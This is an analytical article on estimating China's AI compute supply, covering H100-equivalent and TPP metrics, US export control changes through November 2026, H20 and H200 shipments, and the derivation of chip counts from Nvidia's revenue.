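# Measuring AI compute supply when export controls can tighten suddenly

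## What is counted when AI compute is measured

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing large amounts of data through it, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for computer graphics, are the most widely used. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are also accelerators.

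The amount of compute a country has affects how large a model its companies can train and how many users they can serve. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and judging whether the restrictions work requires an estimate of how much compute China has despite them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip and estimates a total equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90% probability that the true value is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from missing evidence, but estimates based on the same evidence can also differ because their makers counted different things.

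### From designer to user

A chip passes through several firms before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia, AMD or Huawei designs the chip. A chip factory, which for Nvidia is TSMC of Taiwan, prints the circuit on silicon wafers. Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant joins these stacks to the processor. Server builders such as Supermicro assemble the finished chips into machines, and a data centre operator installs them. The operator or a customer who rents from it then runs models on the machines.

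Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that TSMC held about 90% of its market and SK Hynix about 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and expected packaging and memory, rather than wafers, to limit output through 2027. Analysts measure different stages of this supply chain, so their figures differ even when every input is correct. They use a designer's revenue to estimate chips sold, a factory's wafer capacity to estimate chips that could have been made, and a data centre's power supply to estimate chips that it could run.

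### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different strength requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes as its yardstick the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI, uses this definition:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

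The 8 bits are the length of the numbers the chip operates on. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that numbers of this length are widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

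Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US rules had shut out its stronger chips. The H20's peak is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against about 1,979 trillion for the H100. The ratio is 0.15, so about seven H20s count as one H100. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s, which the formula converts to 223,658 H100e.

### Total processing performance

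US export rules need a score too, and they use a slightly different one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, at first multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. A commenter objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the agency accepted that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write the formula as

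TPP = 2 × MAC × b

where MAC is the chip's theoretical peak of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length. Each such step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations and explains the 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The H100 manages about 990 trillion steps per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. The same sum gives the H20 a TPP of 2,368.

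The two measures give similar results for most chips, because halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's operations per second. Dean defines the H100e through TPP, and the H20 counts as 0.15 H100e on both measures. But a chip that ran no faster at 8 bits than at 16 would score half as many H100e on Epoch AI's formula as on Dean's.

BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. Under its rule of November 2026, a data centre may offer Chinese companies up to 12 million in aggregate TPP without a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is the capacity of about 760 H100s.

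### What the unit leaves out

Both scores measure only arithmetic. Comparing the H20 with the H800 shows how much that matters. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The specifications below come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs its AI services on H20s. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these specifications.

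| Specification | H20 | H800 | H20 ÷ H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,352 GB/s | 1.19 |
| Link between chips in a server | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 2.25 |
| Network between servers | 4 × 400 Gb/s | 8 × 400 Gb/s | 0.50 |

A language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory, so how fast it writes often depends on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of that than the H100. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), writing before mass production began, calculated that one of the chips Nvidia was preparing for China would run language models over 20%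 faster than the H100. ChinaTalk also judges the H20 arguably stronger than the H100 for serving users.

Ant Group's experience supports this only in part. Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, at 714 tokens per second per H20 when users could tolerate some delay. At their strictest response times, the rate fell to 423 because a chip with little arithmetic power cannot process large batches of requests quickly. They also used two groups of eight chips to read prompts for each instance of the model, which suggests that reading prompts took about as many chips as writing responses. They published no matching run on H800s, so their results show that the H20 is usable for inference but not how many H20s would match an H800.

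The conversion rate greatly affects a national total. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the same 1.5 million H20s would equal about 1.8 million H800s, eight times the H100e figure. The figure for a chip that both processes prompts and generates answers should fall somewhere between the two. Dean uses TPP for training and memory bandwidth for part of the inference analysis. Most published totals for China use one unit for both, and they understate the H20s' capacity to serve users.

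Some of the gap is deliberate. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 that Del Sozzo and colleagues list among the thresholds in the US rules. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic performance, which the rules limited, and kept its memory bandwidth, which they did not limit at the time. Any chip designed to stay under such a limit will look weakest on the measure the limit uses.

An H800 counts as one full H100e, although Nvidia slowed the links between chips, and training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange results over those links. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and rewrote parts of its software to make up for the slower links. Software also changes a chip's output in ordinary use. One revision of the code that handles one part of the model raised Ant Group's throughput by 16.9% at large batch sizes. ChinaTalk regards the quality of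 Huawei's chips and their software as an open question, so an Ascend's H100e figure reflects Huawei's claims more than measured performance.

H100e doesn't measure reliability either. Nvidia's published peaks assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, and any count based on sales still includes burnt-out chips at their full H100e value. Epoch AI nevertheless considers operations per second the most useful measure, since the chips are made to perform operations. That reasoning is fair for comparing totals over time or training capacity, but it is weaker for China than for the United States, because so much of China's legal supply consists of chips that Nvidia altered to meet export rules.

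### Sold, installed and accessible

A chip can be produced, sold, delivered, installed or in use, and each stage has its own total. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, whether or not they have been switched on. It uses designers' quarterly sales, spreading them evenly where a company's financial quarters do not match the calendar. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that shipments have grown so fast that the last two years account for a large majority of the total. This holds for the world as a whole but fits China's legal imports less well. By ChinaTalk's figures, nearly half of the arithmetic capacity of those imports came from models that US rules had blocked by the end of 2023, so wear matters more there.

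AI chips can also be owned by a company from one country, located in a second and used from a third. A Chinese company may own servers in Malaysia, or rent servers there that an American company owns. Dean counts the owners of compute separately from its end-users, which gives China two different shares of the world total. China's four largest technology companies owned about 9% around the end of 2024. Chinese users had about 14%, since Dean assumed that they also used half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Either figure can be used, but an argument that measures one country's share by ownership and another's by access will count some chips twice. ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably access some of the same rented machines.

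Time adds one more distinction. The stock of compute is what exists at a given date, and the flow is what chip makers add in a period:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired

In April 2025, Dean expected that year's flow, 11 million H100e, to exceed the entire stock at the end of 2024, 8.5 million. A ban on shipments stops the flow into a country but leaves its existing chips running, so when the world's stock grows this fast, the country's share shrinks quickly. If the world's stock grows to 2.25 times its size in a year, the rate in Dean's forecast, a country that starts with 12% and receives nothing more ends the year with just over 5%.

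### The four channels of China's supply

China obtains compute in four ways. Legal imports are chips that foreign companies sell to Chinese customers within US rules, as Nvidia did with the H20 until April 2025. Domestic production covers chips from Chinese designers, with Huawei far ahead of the others. Export controls affect these chips too, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the United States restricts sales of advanced HBM to China. Smuggled chips are physically brought into China in breach of US export rules. Rented compute comes from chips in other countries that Chinese companies use through a cloud service or a lease. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology.

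China's foreign supply of AI compute consists of legal imports, smuggled chips and rented compute. On ChinaTalk's central estimates, these sources account for about two thirds of the country's total supply.

### What an export licence does

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product abroad. Exporters of controlled items must obtain one, and licensing officers can refuse, according to an account of the older US controls by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A ban reported in newspapers is usually a licence requirement with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officers refuse by default. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in these terms. Under case-by-case review, officers weigh each application without that presumption.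 CSET found that case-by-case decisions on the older controls had mostly ended in approval.

The government can therefore reopen or close a trade without changing the list of controlled products. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this in January 2026, when it replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants the same chips for a site in another country.

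A change of this kind only lets companies apply for a licence, and several steps remain before a chip is in a data centre. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them, but warned that they could increase the total drastically.

These changes also take effect quickly. The law exempts BIS from the usual requirements of public notice and a delay before a rule takes effect, and the January rule applied from the day it was published. BIS filed a rule on 16 November that extended its controls to rented compute, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, WilmerHale notes, BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License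 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres already providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount must now obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Unlike a ban on shipments, which reduces only new supply, this rule can take away compute that Chinese companies are already using.

Contingent supply is supply that a government decision can stop or change the price of, before it arrives or while it is in use. An estimate that adds rented servers in Malaysia to Huawei chips in China may accurately count what Chinese companies could use on the date it covers. But China may not be able to rely on all of that compute a year later, and how reliable it is may differ by channel.

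## Export rule changes since 2022 and legal shipments to China

Legal imports are the easiest part of China's supply to count, since the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk is more confident in its figure for legal imports than in its figures for domestic, smuggled or rented compute. Legal imports are also the part of the supply that a government can stop most quickly. Since 2022 Washington has tightened its rules, relaxed them and tightened them again, and Beijing has added its own limits. The table lists the main American decisions and how long exporters had before each one took effect.

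| Date | Decision | Time before it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for the strongest chips, such as the A100 and H100 | Two weeks for chips |
| 17 October 2023 | Licences for the A800 and H800 too | One month on paper, six days for Nvidia |
| 2 December 2024 | Licences for advanced HBM | None, or until 31 December for some items |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licensing worldwide | 120 days from publication; BIS never enforced it |
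| 9 April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | None |
| 14 July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | About a month until the first licences |
| 8 December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | 38 days until the rule of 15 January 2026 |
| 16 November 2026 | Controls on rented compute and on exports to five more countries | Three days, or 90 for existing services |

Most of these decisions gave exporters a month or less. The HBM rule took effect three days before its official publication, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, came with the longest notice. Exporters had 120 days after publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS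 announced in May 2025, as that period was ending, that it would not enforce the rule, so any forecast of chip exports that included it assumed limits that never applied.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that the A100 and H100 now needed a licence for China. On 7 October, BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips. They applied to chips that had both high arithmetic performance and fast links to other chips, with the cut-off for links at 600 GB/s. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them under the cut-off. Chinese customers could buy them for about another year.

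The October 2023 rule removed the link-speed test and relied on arithmetic performance, which put the A800 and H800 over the limit. BIS released the rule on 17 October, and it was due to take effect on 17 November. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately, so the shipments Nvidia had planned for the remaining weeks did not go out. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits, and AMD made the MI308X, a reduced chip for China.

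ChinaTalk, relying on Epoch AI's data, estimates the following legal purchases. The totals are sums of its figures.

| Chip | When Chinese customers could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | about 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
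| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

The counts are calculated from company revenue, so their last digits are not meaningful. ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and the Chinese share of those sales is a guess. There is little of this uncertainty for the A800, H800 and H20, since Nvidia made them for China.

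The October 2023 rule made each legal chip much weaker, but it did not reduce the amount of compute China bought each month. A800 and H800 purchases came to about 155,000 H100e in a year, or nearly 13,000 a month. H20 purchases came to about 224,000 H100e over the 18 months to April 2025, or a little over 12,000 a month. Those 18 months include the time Nvidia needed to design and launch the H20, so the monthly rate was higher while the chip was on sale. Chinese customers made up for the weaker chip by buying six times as many, which required more servers, space and electricity. Steady legal purchases still meant a falling share of the world's compute, because the total was growing so fast.

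### The H20 ban and its reversal

BIS can restrict a product without publishing a rule by telling a company directly that the item requires a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had notified it in this way about the H20 on 9 April, and had told it on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. This closed the gap in the 2023 rule that had allowed Nvidia to reduce a chip's arithmetic performance while keeping its memory bandwidth.

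Nvidia had built up H20 stock and committed to buying more components. It first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, but recorded $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025 because it could reuse some of the materials. In that quarter it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. AMD estimated charges of up to $800 million for the MI308X and recorded about that amount in the following quarter.

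These write-offs are companies' estimates of what they will lose on stock and on orders they can't cancel, not counts of lost chips. The finished chips still exist. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. ChinaTalk's total covers chips that Chinese customers had already bought, so the write-offs don't reduce it.

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of H20 licences. Some Chinese customers received licences in August, and American officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. But Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to 26 October 2025 were about $50 million, roughly one hundredth of their level in the quarter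 of the ban. Although the American restriction had ended, legal H20 shipments were still too small to alter an estimate of compute supply.

Another reversal followed the October 2025 trade truce between the US and China. At the end of September, BIS had extended its licence requirements to affiliates of certain companies on its restricted lists. BIS suspended that rule from 10 November and set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

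### The H200: approval without arrival

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This decision mattered more than the one on the H20 because each H200 adds nearly seven times as much to a national compute total. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so it counts as one H100e.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the decision in its rule of 15 January 2026, which requires case-by-case review and independent testing and caps shipments at half of US volume. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers. According to the rule's text, an applicant must list any remote users of the chips in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Because the testing must take place before export from the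 United States, the chips pass through the country on their way to China and incur a 25% tariff on entering it.

By May 2026 the United States had approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips also need China's permission to enter the country. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

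*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November carried by AsiaOne, showed the effect of the two policies. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter. One person said that several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

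Those 600,000 chips equal about 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal purchases in the table above and about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire supply. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so under those rules the chips have already been exported to China. An estimate based on US licences would therefore include them, but a count of chips in mainland data centres would not. Epoch AI's definition, which covers chips delivered and ready for installation, also seems to exclude them. The chips are a short truck journey from Shenzhen, so the difference could disappear within weeks if Beijing let them all in. If Beijing held to the reported limit of 200,000, at least 400,000 would remain outside the mainland.

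Nvidia's reported sales imply far fewer chips. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H200, according to the Financial Express (2026). Nvidia gave no unit price, but at $25,000 to $32,000 a chip, that revenue would buy about 75,000 to 96,000 H200s. At the same prices, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion to $19 billion.

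Several things could explain the gap. The revenue covers one quarter, while the stock may have accumulated over several. Nvidia books a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so any chips it still owned in Hong Kong would not appear in its revenue. The $2.4 billion may also include Hopper products other than the H200, in which case even 75,000 is too high. The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people whose accounts can't be checked, and it might include chips that suppliers had set aside for China but not yet shipped. The reported deliveries to internet companies are inconclusive. If all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, close to the estimate from revenue, but "several" probably means fewer than ten. Nvidia's revenue may also include chips that customers had paid for but were still in Hong Kong. For the mainland, the evidence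 best supports a figure in the tens of thousands.

Bringing an H200 with a valid US licence into mainland China without Beijing's approval breaks Chinese rules but not American ones, so the chip is not smuggled as smuggling estimates define the term. Reuters did not report whether the chips that came through intermediaries had US licences.

AsiaOne also carried an October Reuters finding that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders could matter more for legal supply than the H200, though, as with the H200, they may not lead to deliveries. If each card counted for as much as an H20, 3 million would add 450,000 H100e, about as much as China's legal purchases of all the earlier chips combined. An estimate that counts only data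 centre chips would leave out these cards.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in would be reason enough to stop shipments. Political pressure in America may also have contributed. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes pressure from lawmakers of both parties, and Nvidia had just set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. The halt cost the company little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its data centre revenue that quarter. Nvidia therefore had no strong commercial reason to wait for either government.

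The H200 went from being permitted to being halted in eleven months, without a formal American ban. China had already shown with the H20 that it can stop legal sales as effectively as the United States can. Legal supply now requires both governments and the seller to agree at the same time.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on rented compute on 15 November, four days before the rule took effect. BIS said in the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it.

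The rule's main new control requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), 334 of the newer B200s are enough to exceed the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice as much, 26.9 million a year, without a licence. Capacity at several sites counts together if they share workloads. A company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese wherever it is.

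"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects the exporter to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre will not or cannot provide these records, BIS presumes that the exporter has knowledge. The control also applies after delivery. If an operator in Malaysia imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence.

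The November rule does not cover two kinds of use. The first is computing for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The second is renting chips in American data centres. Those chips have never been exported, so, as the National Law Review commentary observes, the rule does not by its terms apply to them. An estimate of China's rented compute that includes American data centres should therefore list that part separately.

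The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need one if their supplier reports to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review's summary of the rule, these reports must include the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports may be the most useful part of the rule for measuring compute, because outside researchers have had to piece together chip deliveries in Southeast Asia from news reports and company documents. BIS will now hold a monthly list, at least for American buyers, but it is unclear whether researchers will ever see it. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

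Chip factories outside China now also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a Chinese designer is not a controlled data centre chip. This affects Chinese companies that design their own accelerators and have them made abroad.

It is less clear how far the rule reaches compute that Chinese companies already rent. ChinaTalk estimates this rented compute at about one million H100e, the largest category in its estimate, and a limit of about 760 H100s leaves out only the smallest clusters. Data centres that were already providing such companies with "significant" compute have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. In wording quoted by Morrison Foerster, BIS warns that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". On its face, this threatens their next shipment of chips more than it forbids them to use the chips they have. WilmerHale points out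 that BIS did not say which prohibition such a licence would lift.

BIS has a second argument, which would apply to earlier shipments. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. In the new rule, BIS asserts that this had always covered data centres outside China whose main remote user was a Chinese company, with more than 50% of the computing power. On that reading, many past shipments were violations, and BIS suggests that the companies responsible report themselves.

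The two tests cover different data centres. If Chinese companies rent 4,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s, they use 40% of the site, so the older rule does not apply, but their 63 million TPP is far above the new limit. If they rent 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s, their 9.5 million TPP is under the new limit, but they use 60% of the site, so under BIS's reading the chips needed a licence all along.

BIS's earlier advice on computing services gave many operators good grounds to believe that renting was legal. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which suggests it thought it lacked this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centre projects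 contestable. If a court rejected those claims, the rule would still restrict new chips for these sites, but BIS would have much less power over the chips already there.

Half a year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been more lenient. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China had needed a licence since 17 November 2023 and still did. Exporters had been asking about this because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement into a part of the regulations that BIS later said it would not enforce. The guidance also allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using the chips they had until further notice.

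Between May 2025 and May 2026, when the licence requirement was in doubt, an exporter might have sold chips to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore believing it needed no licence. BIS would regard such a sale as a breach, but the chips would count as smuggled only if someone then moved them into China. Otherwise, they would appear in estimates as compute that a Chinese company owns abroad.

The November rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, removing its country tiers, its control on model weights (the internal numbers of a trained model) and several of its licence exceptions. BIS kept the provision that applies US rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, the controls would have little force over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

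### China's response

The Chinese government objected on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His complaint is consistent with the 600,000 unused H200s in Hong Kong, because Beijing limits imports to favour Chinese chips, and companies that could not get American chips on the mainland had been using them abroad.

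Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and the two countries' tariff truce had been extended to 10 January 2027. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. His party had lost both chambers of Congress earlier that month, which may leave him less room to relax the rules.

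As of 20 November, China had not carried out its threat. It could readily do so by letting its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States lapse. American industry needs these minerals, and the suspension was due to expire later that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing had more to gain from negotiating against further controls before the G20 summit in December than from restricting minerals again. The November rule could still change, since BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

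## Estimates from chip companies' accounts

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they ship. Listed companies must publish their revenue, however, so a researcher who knows a chip's approximate price can estimate how many the company sold. ChinaTalk's counts of A800s, H800s and H20s use this method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains it for the main chip designers, in most detail for Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the AI compute in Epoch AI's database.

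### From Nvidia's revenue to a chip count

Nvidia reports the revenue of its data centre business every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Networking means the cables and switches that connect chips, and has been 15% to 20% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI leaves it out and works on the compute revenue in four steps:

1. Remove income from software and from renting out chips. This came to about $2 billion in 2024, when compute revenue was about $100 billion, so the model treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.
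2. Divide the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors about each model's sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the model's H100e value.

The model repeats these steps for every quarter since early 2022. The whole of Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025) makes a simpler example because almost all the revenue came from three kinds of chip. Compute revenue that year was $102.3 billion. If 97% of it was hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion, nearly all in the last quarter, and the H20 accounted for about 13% of sales, or $12.9 billion. That leaves $75.3 billion for the Hopper generation, in which Epoch AI groups the H100 and H200 because Nvidia never reported them separately. The prices below are the midpoints of Epoch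 AI's ranges, and the B200's H100e value comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
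| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.58 million |

This simplified calculation comes close to the full model. Epoch AI's database also has 2.67 million Hopper chips for calendar year 2024. It has only about 201,000 B200s, because it counts the third of the last fiscal quarter that falls in January towards 2025.

The table uses one price per chip, but nobody outside Nvidia and its customers knows the true average. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for Hopper chips in 2024. At those prices, the $75.3 billion would have bought between 2.35 million and 3 million chips. The model combines this uncertainty with the others by drawing a price, a hardware share and a product mix at random from their ranges, calculating the number of chips, and repeating this many times. The estimate is the middle result, and the interval covers the central 90% of results. For July to September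 2024, this Monte Carlo estimate is 791,000 Hopper chips, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. The interval's accuracy depends on the ranges that Epoch AI chose.

Choosing the price ranges is difficult because published prices sometimes refer to a bare chip and sometimes to a chip's share of a complete server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than its chips alone. If Nvidia sold mostly complete servers, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would give far too many chips. One 2023 article estimated that only about 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue came from servers it had packaged itself, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the others. Epoch AI therefore raised its price estimates only a little. Its range for 2024 is above the $20,000 to $23,000 that the research firm SemiAnalysis gave for H100s that September, probably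 because the H200, which has more memory, raised the average.

The product mix can matter more than the price. At the prices in the table, $1 billion buys about 12,000 H100e of H20s, 35,000 of Hopper chips or 68,000 of B200s, so assigning revenue to the wrong chip changes the compute total even if the revenue figure is right. Nvidia describes the mix fairly precisely for some quarters. It told investors, for instance, that Blackwell was nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. For other quarters, Epoch AI estimates the shares from launch dates and general comments. It also assumes that Nvidia sold no L40s, a weaker data centre chip launched in 2023, so its model counts any revenue from them as H100 revenue.

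### The check against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. He counted each Blackwell chip as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the second figure means 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips over the same period, which is 8% above Huang's Hopper figure and 15% below his adjusted Blackwell figure.

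Rounding could account for the Hopper gap, since Huang's figures were round numbers. But he also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while the model assigns Hopper about $126 billion. The extra $26 billion could include servers sold with the chips, more software income than assumed, or L40s. L40s probably explain little of it, because one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. Some of the revenue could also have come from the A100 or Blackwell.

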